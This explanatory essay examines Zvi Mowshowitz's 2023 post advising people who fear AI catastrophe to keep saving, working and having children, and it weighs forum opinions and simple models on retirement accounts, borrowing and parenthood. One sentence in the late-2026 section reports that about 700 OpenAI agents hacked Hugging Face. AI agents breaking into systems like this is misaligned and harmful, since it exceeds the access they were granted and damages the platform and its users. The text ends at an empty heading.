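# Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI: Practical Advice for the Worried" and the case for living a normal life

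## What the post says and why

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, a blog post published on 1 March 2023, is for people who fear that artificial intelligence will kill everyone and want to know what that means for their savings, jobs and plans for a family. Mowshowitz's answer to nearly every question is that readers should go on living mostly as they would have anyway.

The fear was about two decades old by then. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued that a machine far more capable than people would probably destroy humanity while pursuing its own aims if it were built without a reliable way of giving it human ones. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the argument to a much wider audience. In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and transformative AI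 means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's "timelines" are their estimate of how soon either will arrive. "P(doom)" is the probability someone assigns to AI killing everyone or permanently ruining the future.

Mowshowitz worked as a professional gambler and trader before writing about AI, and he discusses that career with Patrick McKenzie in the interview *Bet on it*. He describes his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, as now primarily about AI. He wrote the 2023 post as questions and answers, taking some questions from Twitter and others from recent conversations.

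Mowshowitz thought that AGI, if people created it reasonably soon, would very likely wipe out everything of value, and he remarked that Yudkowsky considered this even more likely. Mowshowitz was much less sure that AGI would come soon. Yudkowsky would have been very surprised if it had not arrived by 2050, while Mowshowitz expected it to take substantially longer and was less confident in his timelines.

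### The case for an ordinary life

The post's central claim is the motto "Normal Life is Worth Living", which Mowshowitz applies even to someone with a very high P(doom) in the near future. He points out that people have lived under the threat of nuclear war for generations, and that for far longer some believers have expected Judgment Day, often on a stated date. He says those believers often made bad decisions even given what they believed. He also gives the famous example of RAND, the corporation that worked on American nuclear strategy, whose employees, he says, saved nothing for retirement because they doubted they would live that long. A reader looked for a source for the RAND story and could not find one, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration than as evidence.

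Mowshowitz then lists short reasons without ranking or connecting them. The most obvious is a hedge, since a normal future could still happen and anyone who has spent their savings and quit their job would have to live in it. If *p* is the probability of such a future, *L* the damage a drastic plan would do there, and *G* the extra enjoyment the plan brings now, the plan is worth it only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. Even a pessimist should expect *L* to be large. When Annapurna (2026) asked the forum LessWrong in November, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, a user called Ustice replied that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because it contains the rest of their life. With *p* at 0.2, a spree has to do more than a fifth as much good as the damage it would do to the decades after it.

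The more distinctive part of the argument is about *G*. Mowshowitz thinks there are few good ways to get much more pleasure now by giving up a lot in the normal case. Bringing some spending forward helps a little, but the returns fall quickly. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month, perhaps a year, but then it feels empty and people come to dread the future. If he is right, *G* shrinks to around zero or below, and the size of *p* hardly matters. He bases this on his own judgement of how people work, cites no study, and allows that "each of us is different".

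Failing to prepare for a normal future also does harm in the present in several other ways. People who are unprepared know it, and this is stressful, especially when ordinary problems start to loom. Their family and friends care whether they are prepared, and employers and colleagues notice too. People who stop living in the ordinary world gradually lose the ability to relate to others in it. Mowshowitz also worries that staking everything on a forecast harms a person's judgement, because admitting the forecast was wrong becomes very hard and the person will be tempted not to check whether it was.

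The post's last reason for living a normal life is that it helps people work to reduce the danger. Burning out or sinking into existential angst does no good, and a chance to help may come later that only a sane, healthy and solvent person can take. Mowshowitz doesn't object to fighting for a doomed cause, but he thinks people fight better, especially over years, if they also live a normal life.

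Only the value of the hedge scales directly with *p*. The fading pleasure, the strained friendships and the reluctance to admit error all set in before anyone learns which future has arrived, so they would count against a drastic plan even if a normal future had only a 1% chance. The value of staying solvent in case an opportunity comes depends on whether there is still something to influence. Stress about being unprepared is a mixed case, since it troubles people only to the extent that they believe they may have to face the consequences.

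However, all of these reasons apply only if there is enough time for the consequences to arrive. If the world were certain to end in six weeks, no one would have time to get bored or face their creditors. Mowshowitz replied that even the most extreme expectations he had seen, a high probability of doom within the decade, left enough time. Very short timelines would therefore weaken the argument in a way that a high P(doom) would not.

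Mowshowitz also answered a familiar taunt, that people who really believed in doom would be running up debts and burning their bridges. The taunt has some force against someone who says the world is definitely ending soon, but very little against someone who says it might end and nobody can tell when, because most normal behaviour makes sense on that view too. He thought the confusion was dangerous because onlookers who notice that nobody is betting their life on doom conclude that they can ignore the possibility. He pointed out that warning others or working on the problem requires vastly less certainty than gambling a financial future on doom.

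Mowshowitz qualified his advice to live a normal life. He did not want readers to adopt his probabilities or their friends', and he thought anyone whose major decisions or sleep depend on AI risk should build their own model of it. He recommended some small changes, such as doing the most important things on a bucket list early and giving fun a somewhat higher priority. He would consider different advice on at least one matter, having children, for people in a position to work directly on the danger, but he could think of only a very small number of names and told the reader "yours is not one of them". Many people put the subject out of mind. He did not recommend this because he thought it gave up some value, but he considered it much better than ruin and despair.

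### Three outcomes, and an objection about doom

People making choices about money, children or work face three possible futures. In a normal future, AI matters, but careers, savings and families still work roughly as they do now. In a transformed future, AI changes almost everything, but people survive. In a catastrophe, AI kills everyone or destroys nearly all value. Hedging means making choices that would turn out tolerably well in several of these futures instead of betting on one.

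Separating the outcomes helps address a complaint from one reader, who commented under the post that Mowshowitz kept conflating short timelines with certain doom. Some of the questions, the reader wrote, depend on how soon AI transforms the world and hardly at all on whether people survive it. The phrase "end of the world" added to the confusion because it could mean either the transformation or human extinction.

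Two people can have the same P(doom) but very different chances of a normal future. The chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is the chance of AGI in that period multiplied by the chance that AGI, once it exists, leads to catastrophe. Suppose Anna thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does, while Ben puts those chances at 10% and 90%. Both have a P(doom) of 9% for the decade. If AGI that goes well produces a transformed future, Ben has a 90% chance of a normal one, while Anna has a 10% chance of a normal future and an 81% chance of a transformed one. "Prepare for a normal future" is therefore excellent advice for Ben but rather poor advice for Anna.

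Public figures who expect powerful AI soon disagree in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk told a podcast audience in January 2026 not to worry about putting money away for retirement in ten or twenty years, because AI and robotics would bring a world without scarcity. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has stopped saving for retirement because he expects AI to kill everyone.

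The complaint applies more to the post's emphasis than to its logic. Near the start, Mowshowitz tells readers to estimate the probability of transformative AI and then the probability of each outcome if it arrives, which is the separation the reader wanted. But most of his general reasons compare a normal future with doom, and he covers the transformed future in a few lines. There he says that some such worlds call for no preparation, that in others it is very important to start with capital, and that health, good habits and flexibility are sensible places to begin.

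The probability a person needs to know depends on the decision. Ten years of professional training may be wasted in a transformed future and certainly will be in a catastrophe, so the decision to train depends mainly on how soon either might arrive. Good health and capital are useless after a catastrophe but might be worth more than ever in a transformed future, so P(doom) matters a great deal when deciding how much to invest in them.

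### Planning for the futures where choices count

Other people have reached Mowshowitz's conclusion from different premises. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, described his approach in *Personal AI Planning* (2024). He expected that AI might bring serious changes within two to five years, and he planned for them at work but mostly ignored them at home. He used historical returns and utility prices to decide in favor of solar panels and against a heat pump. He also booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, saved for retirement and raised his children for what he called "the world of the recent past".

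Kaufman defended this by arguing that his private choices matter more in some futures than in others. He thinks most futures with extremely capable AI are either very good or very bad, and if everyone ends up rich or dead, how well his family saved will not matter much. His decisions matter most in futures where AI is only about as transformative as the internet, so he thinks those are the ones to plan for, whether or not they are the most likely. He listed some exceptions. He had become more willing to put up with sore wrists and joints instead of accepting treatments that cause discomfort now for benefits much later, since medicine might soon improve quickly. He also wondered whether the solar panels had been a mistake because they tied up money.

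A pessimist can reach the same conclusion by a different argument. In a comment on Kaufman's *AI Tweets* (2026), a list of short claims, a campaigner for a pause in AI development argued that the safety problems are so hard that humanity survives mostly in worlds where a long, globally coordinated pause has halted progress. On this view, if the commenter survives, the future will probably be fairly normal, so that is the future to plan for. For example, someone might give catastrophe 80%, a normal future 15% and a transformed one 5%. They would think a normal future unlikely overall, but would give it a 75% chance if humanity survives. Haiku, a volunteer with the campaign group PauseAI, describes a similar policy of continuing to invest in retirement and personal relationships, as preparation for both an AI bust and a deliberate halt.

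The commenter gave the example of a partner who is doing a doctorate in mathematics education and hopes to reform how American schools teach the subject. Another participant objected that work that is useful only if there is a pause can usually wait, since a pause would leave time for it, and that effort now does more good if it makes a pause more likely. This is a strong argument about how to improve the world, but it applies poorly to private life. While education reform can start the year after a treaty, people who let their friendships and good health go while waiting for one can't go back and keep them.

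Both arguments fail if a transformed future with survivors is likely and people's starting positions carry over into it. The campaigner assumes such a future is unlikely, and Kaufman assumes his own preparations would make no difference in it. A reader raised this with Kaufman in 2024, suggesting that a person's money, power and health at some crucial moment might determine whether they live for a very long time and on what terms. The reader admitted to not following this advice, partly because they expected progress to stall first. For anyone who, like Anna, expects AI soon and expects to survive it, the main question is how much starting positions will matter.

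*You will be OK*, an essay on the same worry, bases the advice on a more optimistic view. Its author says a more accurate title would have expressed the belief that readers will most likely be fine and that, in any case, they should spend most of their time acting as though they will be. Mowshowitz can accept only the second part. He wrote his post for people who, like him, do not think they will most likely be fine.

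People in these discussions often cite C. S. Lewis's "On Living in an Atomic Age" (1948), which advised readers to live as they would have lived when plague visited London almost every year, or when Viking raiders might land on any night. If the bomb came, Lewis wanted people to be doing ordinary things, such as playing tennis, rather than huddling in fear. The parallel is imperfect, since plague and raiders left survivors to carry on and extinction would not. But his advice about daily life still applies when the risk is extinction, because everyone has always had to make plans without knowing when they would die.

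Soares replied to Lewis on a podcast in October 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports his alternative: "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, but he does not think the outcome is inevitable, and tennis looks like a strange use of time if lobbying might prevent the explosion. Mowshowitz is closer to Soares than to Lewis on this, and wrote that he would rather go down fighting, but he disagrees with Soares about how much of private life people should give up for the fight.

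### The premise of uncertainty in late 2026

The parts of the argument that rely on hedging require a normal future to be a realistic possibility. In 2023 Mowshowitz described two ways it could happen. AI progress might stall as developers ran out of training data and ideas, leaving systems not much more capable than those of the time. Or regulatory and other barriers might keep AI from affecting much of life or the economy.

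The first has failed as he worded it. The systems of early 2023 wrote passable essays but made elementary mistakes in arithmetic. In 2026 an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In *AI #181* (2026), one of his weekly updates, Mowshowitz judged that the 2026 predictions in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, had mostly come true. Progress could still stall, but a plateau at the present level would leave everyone with access to extremely capable systems. The objector in the discussion of mathematics education added that many long-range plans do not even allow for the disruption that existing AI has yet to cause.

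Barriers look more plausible than they did when Mowshowitz wrote. He had in mind rules and frictions that slow adoption, but in 2026 people are discussing stopping development on purpose, particularly since July, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, written by a pause advocate who became warier of a pause while examining the question, says that after this and other incidents a pause or slowdown "seems pretty likely".

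Politicians have given less sign of it. On 10 August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, calling for a halt and warning that the Senate would act if they did not. According to MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026), two reporters then asked other prominent politicians for their views. About half, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom, did not respond. Nobody endorsed the halt, and only Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, criticised it, asking how anyone would use the extra time. This is weak evidence that a pause will come soon, but it also suggests that opposition to one is not yet firm.

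Forecasts now range from a year or two to beyond most readers' lifetimes. At the short end, Kaufman wrote in August that most people should plan for one to three more years in which they can contribute productively. He has made a small bet on this. If fewer than half of Americans of prime working age have jobs in August 2029, his opponent gives $75 to charity; otherwise Kaufman gives $50. Around 80% have had jobs in recent years. Kaufman breaks even if his chance of winning is 40%. He asked for favourable odds because in some of the worlds where he is right, nobody will be left to pay.

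Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives forecasts that cover a much wider range of dates. He puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2027, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions* he estimates the wait between AGI and an AI that could, given its own laboratories and factories, make a century of technological progress in a year. He sees a 25% chance that this takes less than two years, a 50% chance of less than ten, and a 75% chance of less than fifty, which leaves a 25% chance that it takes fifty years or more. During such a wait people would still grow old and need somewhere to live, although life would differ from 2023 because machines could do most office work.

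Mowshowitz has apparently revisited the post once in public, in a comment beneath it that reads as his own and dates from around the start of 2025. The commenter says he often links back to the post, no longer endorses quite everything in it, and thinks the core messages "still seem true even with things seeming further along", but that it should probably have an update for 2025. Another reader pressed for an update because they had wanted to send the post to a friend who was newly afraid of AI, but found the opening out of date. This reader thought stalled progress and regulatory friction had become less likely than world leaders waking up and adopting a halfway sensible policy.

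Over the same period, Kaufman has shortened his horizon for useful work to a few years, and he now suggests that people whose plans for improving the world need more than three years to have an effect should consider different ones. But he also warns against living in a way that would leave you destitute if things take longer, which is in keeping with Mowshowitz's 2023 advice.

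## Saving, borrowing and investing

Mowshowitz's financial advice differs only a little from what a cautious financial planner would tell anyone. He says people should save most, though not quite all, of what they would have saved if they had never heard of AI risk. He advises against running up debts they never mean to repay, with an exception for mortgages, and against buying shares in AI companies that might be short of funds.

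Mowshowitz prefers to talk about building up assets, because assets give a person some influence over the future whether or not they ever retire. He thinks cash would be highly valuable in some extreme situations, so his case for saving does not depend on a normal future.

Elon Musk's advice to stop worrying about retirement assumes that AI will end scarcity. Allison Schrager, who also calls herself an AI optimist, replies to him in her column *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026). In her best case, AI cures cancer, so people live longer and need money for more years of retirement. They will still want human company, and carers' wages will probably rise because AI cannot do that work. Her argument is good if AI makes the economy richer and people still work for pay, but it is weaker if Musk is right about scarcity.

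### People who have stopped saving

Nate Soares stopped saving for the opposite reason. According to Gioino, he still has the 401(k) he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. A 401(k) is a US workplace retirement account with tax advantages and, usually, a 10% penalty for withdrawals before age 59½. Contributions of $10,000 a year at a 7% return would have grown to about $138,000 over that decade. That alone does not make his decision a mistake, since a risk can be real and not come about, but it shows roughly what not saving costs if the world carries on.

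Some of his colleagues in the field have done the same on a smaller scale. At a London party in the summer of 2022, an alignment researcher (someone who tries to make AI systems do what people intend) said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The guest who later described this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, warned that their memory of the stories was so-so. Several readers replied that they were still paying into their own pensions.

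In early 2024, soon after Google announced its model Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI announced its video generator Sora, another reader regretted every pension contribution. The reader explained that their median forecast for AI had moved less than the latest dates they considered plausible, which were now closer. Those late dates are the right ones to look at for a pension, because a 30-year-old whose median date for transformative AI is fifteen years away will need a pension mainly if the AI arrives much later than that.

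In Annapurna's LessWrong thread, the first two people to reply both argued for continuing to save. One of them, StanislavKrym, argued that if AI is about to create a permanent underclass, anyone who sees it coming has a reason to stay out of it, and therefore to keep saving. Ustice was trying to be more careful with money to get through a strange period. In an older discussion, *Rational retirement plans*, a participant who was unsure whether savings would matter kept saving mainly for a sense of normalcy. People who answer forum questions are not a representative sample, so the reasons they give are more useful than the number who agree.

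Others have compromised. A 34-year-old who commented on Mowshowitz's post in 2023 still planned to save some money, but less than a few years earlier, and to spend the difference now. Another reader was eating out more and renting a slightly nicer apartment, and accepted that this might mean working longer if things were still normal in 2050. Both approaches are close to what Mowshowitz recommends.

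Mowshowitz's example of people who stopped saving, the nuclear strategists at RAND, has some basis. Andrew Rice's profile *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn't Get to Leak* (2017) draws on a memoir by Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg writes that he doubted he and his colleagues would save the world, so he did not bother to pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. He lived to 92. This confirms the story for one analyst but does not show whether RAND's employees in general did the same.

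A small amount of research looks at how people save when they expect to die early. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who wrote about AI and interest rates around the start of 2023, found a few papers in which people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. They judged that this work had severe limitations for their purpose and put more trust in studies of individual life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people responded by saving more and spending more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So people do invest less in the future when they expect a shorter life. But someone with the Huntington's gene knows far more about what will happen to them, and when, than anyone knows about what will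 happen with AI.

### How much less to save

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed a rule for people who want to save less without stopping entirely. Under this rule, they estimate the chance, X%, that transformative AI will not have arrived before they plan to retire, then save X% as much as they otherwise would.

A simple model helps to test this. As an illustration, take someone who has a fixed sum to divide between now and retirement, earns no interest and will have no other income. With probability *p* they reach a normal retirement, and in every other outcome money is worthless. Assume also that their utility is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending does them the same amount of good. They then choose the share *s* to save that maximises

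ln(1 − *s*) + *p* ln(*s*),

and the answer is *s* = *p*/(1 + *p*). A person who is certain of a normal retirement saves half the sum. At *p* = 0.5 they save a third of it, which is two thirds of the normal amount, while the rule would have them save only half the normal amount. At *p* = 0.2 they save a third of the normal amount, and the rule gives a fifth. The rule cuts too deep because each further dollar taken out of a small retirement fund hurts more than the one before. Its proposer had already suspected this, since some initial calculations had pointed to saving somewhat more.

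Other income in retirement changes the result. If the person will also receive a pension worth a fraction *y* of their present sum, the formula becomes *s* = (*p* − *y*)/(1 + *p*), or zero if *p* is smaller than *y*. With *y* at 0.2, someone with *p* = 0.5 should save exactly half the normal amount, which matches the rule, and someone with *p* = 0.2 should save nothing. Money already in an account also counts as later income. A pessimist could therefore stop adding to their savings without being reckless, provided that the existing balance would support them in old age.

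A bigger problem is that the rule assumes money will be useless once transformative AI arrives. Anna and Ben, from the earlier example, each have a 91% chance of living through the next decade. If both plan to retire at the end of it, under the rule Ben would save 90% of the normal amount and Anna only 10%, because she expects AGI to arrive and go well. That would be sensible if she could count on abundance for everyone, but disastrous if she survived into a world where wages had collapsed and people lived on what they owned.

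The model can include such a world. Suppose a normal retirement has a probability of 0.5, and a transformed future in which savings matter just as much has a further probability of 0.3. Then 0.8 replaces 0.5 in the original formula, and the person saves 44% of their sum, almost 90% of the normal amount. If savings matter twice as much in the transformed future, they save 52%, which is more than someone who has never thought about AI would save. The rule's proposer made an exception for people whose jobs AI might soon automate. Since AI threatens many jobs, this exception may cover most of the people who would want to use the rule.

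### The 10% penalty

Mowshowitz says savers can empty a retirement account in about a week, paying a penalty of only 10% of the funds plus the income tax that was always due. He is answering a common objection from worried savers, that the money may be out of reach when they need it. He adds that the compounded tax advantages exceed the penalty within a few years.

We can check this with a dollar of pre-tax pay, a 24% income tax rate both now and at withdrawal, and a 7% annual return. In a traditional 401(k), the whole dollar grows untaxed. If the saver withdraws it early after *n* years, they lose 24% to tax and 10% to the penalty and keep 0.66 × 1.07ⁿ. In an ordinary account, the saver pays income tax first, invests the remaining 76 cents and pays tax on the gains. The third column of the table assumes the saver has a one-in-four chance of paying the penalty, so its expected cost is 2.5%.

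| Tax on gains in the ordinary account | Years until the 401(k) is ahead, if the saver pays the penalty | Years, with a one-in-four chance of paying it |
|---|---|---|
| 24% every year | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| 15% every year | 14.3 | 3.4 |
| 15% once, on sale | 31.0 | 3.7 |

Someone who buys and holds an index fund is closest to the bottom row, because they owe tax on dividends each year but on price gains only when they sell. If that person is sure to withdraw early, Mowshowitz's claim is much too optimistic, but it holds up well for people who think they probably won't need the money early.

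The difference matters more now that many people's forecasts are so short. Someone who empties the account after three years ends up with about 11% less than they would have in an ordinary account. If they leave the money in for thirty years and pay no penalty, they end up with 15% more than in an ordinary account taxed once, on sale, or 34% more than in one with a 15% tax every year.

Two common circumstances favour the 401(k). The first is an employer match. If it is more than about 15%, it immediately outweighs the penalty, as long as the employee has worked there long enough to keep it. A worker whose employer adds 50 cents to each dollar could withdraw 99 cents straight away, after tax and penalty, compared with the 76 cents they would have had without the account. The second is losing a job. Someone who saved while in the 24% bracket and withdraws while in the 12% bracket loses 22%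 to tax and the penalty instead of 24% to tax, so they gain even if the savings haven't grown. This works for modest withdrawals, since a large one would push them back into higher brackets.

In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Jeff Kaufman argues that people overestimate how hard it is to take money out of retirement accounts early. He mostly discusses the Roth 401(k), in which savers pay income tax before contributing and owe none on the growth if they follow the rules. They can move the money into a Roth individual retirement account and withdraw their original contributions without tax or penalty. Five years after opening the account, they can also withdraw the gains early in some cases, such as through a fixed series of payments or in certain kinds of hardship. Kaufman adds that money in a 401(k) has some protection from bankruptcy and lawsuits and generally doesn't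 count in means tests.

Readers of that post pointed out that the regular payments are inflexible and that missing one can bring severe penalties. One reader, who expects AI capabilities to explode well before they reach age 59½, prefers traditional contributions because early withdrawals of Roth gains are subject to ordinary income tax as well as the penalty. Kaufman warns that some withdrawals need the employer's permission or are open only to people who have left the company. Mowshowitz's "about a week" may therefore be wrong for someone who still has the job, and an emergency fund should be somewhere easier to reach.

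### Borrowing against the end of the world

Mowshowitz thinks people should not borrow on the expectation that the world will end before the loan is due unless they are very confident that drastic change is close and have a good way to use the money to alter the outcome. Someone who intends to repay a loan due in 2033 has to start preparing for that now, so the loan gives them very little extra to spend. If they don't intend to repay it and have the timing wrong, they will be in serious trouble, possibly just before money starts to matter most.

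He was partly answering a more sophisticated version of the idea. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had argued that if people expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would show it. People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead, and little reason if they expect to be rich. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. A standard formula in economics puts this as

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*,

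where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance of dying), *g* is the growth they expect, and *θ* is how fast extra spending loses its value to them. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% lifts the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

At the end of 2022, the American 30-year interest rate, after inflation, was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues' model predicted a rate of 5.9% under Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI progress and 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The prediction depended little on whether AI would be safe, rising only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the chance of misalignment went from zero to 100%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either such forecasts predicted transformative AI too early or the market was wrong. Anyone who thought the market was wrong could borrow money or bet against government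 bonds, which lose value when rates rise.

A bet on doom pays only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the winnings. A commenter on their post argued that professional traders avoid the bet because they would die before collecting if they were right, and would be embarrassed and lose their jobs if they were wrong, so prices don't move. A reader who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund confirmed that nobody in those markets talked about AI causing a huge rise in growth, and thought bond yields would be unlikely to reflect it even if they did. If so, low rates are weak evidence about when AI will arrive, but betting against bonds is also a poor trade. Chow and colleagues accepted that the trade makes less sense for people who are very sceptical of markets and also expect AI to take over suddenly.

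Mowshowitz thought the trade was mediocre even for someone who expected abundance. He put its return at about 10% under favourable assumptions, though one reader could not account for that figure. He argued that shares in companies that would profit from AI were a better way to back the same belief. He also thought a believer would gain more from avoiding mistakes than from making clever bets. The main mistake, in his view, was tying up money for years in something hard to sell, because in some futures having cash at the right moment could be enormously valuable.

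The case for borrowing does not depend on other investors changing their minds. Chow and colleagues gave the example of a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and otherwise expects the same income as now. A $10 loan at zero interest costs them $5 on average, and they should want to borrow at any rate below 100%. The reasoning is correct, but it leaves out how much they should borrow. For illustration, suppose again that the person has logarithmic utility. At zero interest they would borrow a third of a year's income, because if they survive they have to live on what is left after repaying it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction in the coming year and can borrow at 8% would borrow about 1.4% of a year's income. Above 11%, which is less than most credit cards charge, they would not borrow at all.

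This bears on the charge that worried people don't believe what they say. Chow and colleagues make the charge politely, urging anyone whose short timelines were sincere, and "not merely a belief in a belief", to consider how much they could earn by betting. Some people have acted on their beliefs. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds, and others have let their pensions lapse. But a lack of debt is poor evidence of insincerity if a sincere person who saw a 10% annual risk of doom would borrow only about the price of a weekend away. It would be stronger evidence against someone who was almost certain of doom within a year or two and could borrow at low interest.

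Both sides see a case for borrowing in one situation, when spending now could make a catastrophe less likely. Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing to fund AI safety work, because waiting would waste the money's effect. Mowshowitz agrees that such a plan would change his answer, but he did not think the people asking him about debt had one.

### Houses and AI companies

Mowshowitz treats a mortgage differently because it lets ordinary people borrow for decades at a fixed rate, with good tax treatment. In 2021 he took out a 30-year mortgage at 2.5%, and by early 2023 he reckoned that he had made more from it than from all his other income since. He says AI was not the main reason for the decision, though it made him keener to take out the mortgage and to borrow more. By the time he gave his advice, buyers could no longer borrow as cheaply, because the 30-year rate after inflation had risen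 by about two percentage points during 2022.

Mowshowitz's answer on buying a house is "maybe". A house ties up capital and ties its owner to one place, so he suggests that buyers consider how hard the decision would be to undo. He also wondered whether AI would make building more efficient and so lower the value of existing homes, but he doubted that cheaper methods would lead to many more houses. A fixed loan is attractive to someone who expects upheaval within a few years, but most people can get one only by buying a house, which they may not be able to sell quickly.

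Mowshowitz's advice on AI shares is mainly ethical. He thinks investment gives AI companies more money and ambition and so brings the danger closer. In 2023 he made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which he thought had so much cash that their share prices hardly affected what they could spend. A reader objected that a high share price helps a company because it can raise the same money by issuing fewer new shares, but added that one person's purchase makes no difference, since hedge funds quickly trade the price back to what they think the shares are worth. That defence applies to shares bought from other investors on the open market, but not to money put directly into a start-up, which the company can spend on more research.

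AI shares are also an obvious hedge for people who fear for their jobs, because they might rise in the same futures where wages fall. A computer science student on the Effective Altruism Forum planned to buy them for this reason as soon as the student had money to save, and spoke of thousandfold returns. Another user thought the plan reasonable but suggested diversifying. A broad index fund is a simple compromise. Schrager bets on AI this way, and someone who shares Mowshowitz's worries would get much of the hedge from the fund's large technology companies without financing a start-up.

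## Having children

Mowshowitz is firmer about children than about money. He says it still makes sense to try to have them, and he hesitates only about the few people he thinks are uniquely placed to reduce the danger from AI.

Only one of Mowshowitz's reasons for having children concerns the child. He would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all", so he thinks a life is worth starting even if AI cuts it short. He also thinks children make their parents' lives and the world better, even if the world then ends. They give parents hope and something to protect, and other people take parents more seriously. Raising them teaches things that help a person think about AI. He thinks parents lose less creative work than people fear, because nobody can do very much of it in a day.

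The reason that concerns the child matters most. People can take a job or a mortgage simply because it makes them happier, but a parent's happiness would be a poor reason to have a child who was likely to have a bad life.

### Whether a short life is worth starting

Julia Wise, who works in effective altruism and is married to Jeff Kaufman, reaches the same view in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). She says a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child given the risk of nuclear war, and the priest said yes. Wise thinks most children have a pretty good time from about the age of one, so even another five, ten or twenty years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. This is weak evidence, since they are happy children in a stable home. Wise admits there is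 no good data on children's happiness.

Some people would choose a short life for themselves over no life at all. One participant in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life* expects to be dead by their forties but still plans to marry and have children. They would rather have lived to five and been killed by a falling turtle than never have lived.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post had decided against having children. They would love to have healthy children who outlived them by a while, but they didn't expect that and did not want their children to die early. They added that their career had nothing to do with it. This reader could think a short life has value and still hold that a child who dies at eight loses a great deal, whereas not conceiving a child deprives no one. Someone who sees it this way can count an early death as a reason against having a child without counting the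 good years as a reason in favour. Mowshowitz's preference for existing briefly does not refute this view, since he already exists.

The usual reply is that about half of all children died before they were 15 in preindustrial times, so anyone who thinks an even chance of early death rules out parenthood has to condemn nearly every parent who lived then. But the risks differ for parents with several children. If four children each had an independent 50% chance of surviving smallpox, their parents would lose all four one time in sixteen, whereas a 50% chance of AI killing everyone is a 50% chance of losing all four. This difference matters to the parents but not to each child, whose own risk is the same either way.

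Parents may also suffer long before anything happens. A commenter in *Would you have a baby in 2024* argued that people who think their child is going to die too live with much more anguish. Elsewhere on LessWrong, someone approaching the age to start a family asked how they could look at their children without mourning them from the first day, and whether such children's happiness would be false. The parent of a toddler answered that their own childhood joy had come from things like books and games, without any thought of the future. Another person, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about four years, was among the most pessimistic forecasters and was expecting a child that year, replied that they thought most children's joy simply doesn't depend on hope for the future. So a high P(doom) doesn't have to make parenthood unbearable, though people who already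 lose sleep over AI have reason to wonder how they would cope.

### Fates worse than an early death

Some readers fear extinction less than s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post was very averse to having children because they did not want to create "a being that may suffer unimaginably".

The argument that a short life is better than none does not answer this. Suppose a full life has value *F* and a life cut short by AI has a smaller value *C*, both positive. If *q* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of the child's life is (1 − *q*)*F* + *qC*, which is positive however high *q* is. Now add a probability *s* that the child ends up in an outcome of extreme suffering, with badness *S*:

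(1 − *q* − *s*)*F* + *qC* − *sS*.

This can be negative even when *s* is tiny. Suppose a full life is worth 80, a short one is worth 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If *s* is one in a thousand, the total turns negative once the suffering is about 560 times as bad as a full life is good. Someone imagining endless suffering may not find that figure extreme.

Very good outcomes can be as extreme as very bad ones, and the objector conceded that a child might live for billions of years in utopia. Whether to have a child then depends on how likely each extreme is and on whether suffering should count for more than happiness.

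Another reader replied that people now alive are very unlikely to suffer maximally, and believed most of the forum agreed. Researchers who study s-risks are often concerned about other victims, such as computer programs that can suffer or wild animals that people take to other planets. By some definitions, a thousand copies of the present Earth would count as an s-risk because they would contain a thousand times as much suffering. A high estimate for s-risks in general is therefore weak evidence of danger to a particular child. The objector accepted that definitions vary. A third participant thought an AI might keep people alive because doing so would take few resources and experiments on them might be slightly useful.

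The reply greatly reduces the worry but does not remove it, because nobody in the exchange estimated how likely it is that a child born now would live to suffer in this way. Wise doesn't estimate this either. She says her argument assumes that the worst case is death, not dystopia or torture, admits she hasn't thought the alternative through, and advises anyone undecided to think about it more.

### What waiting costs

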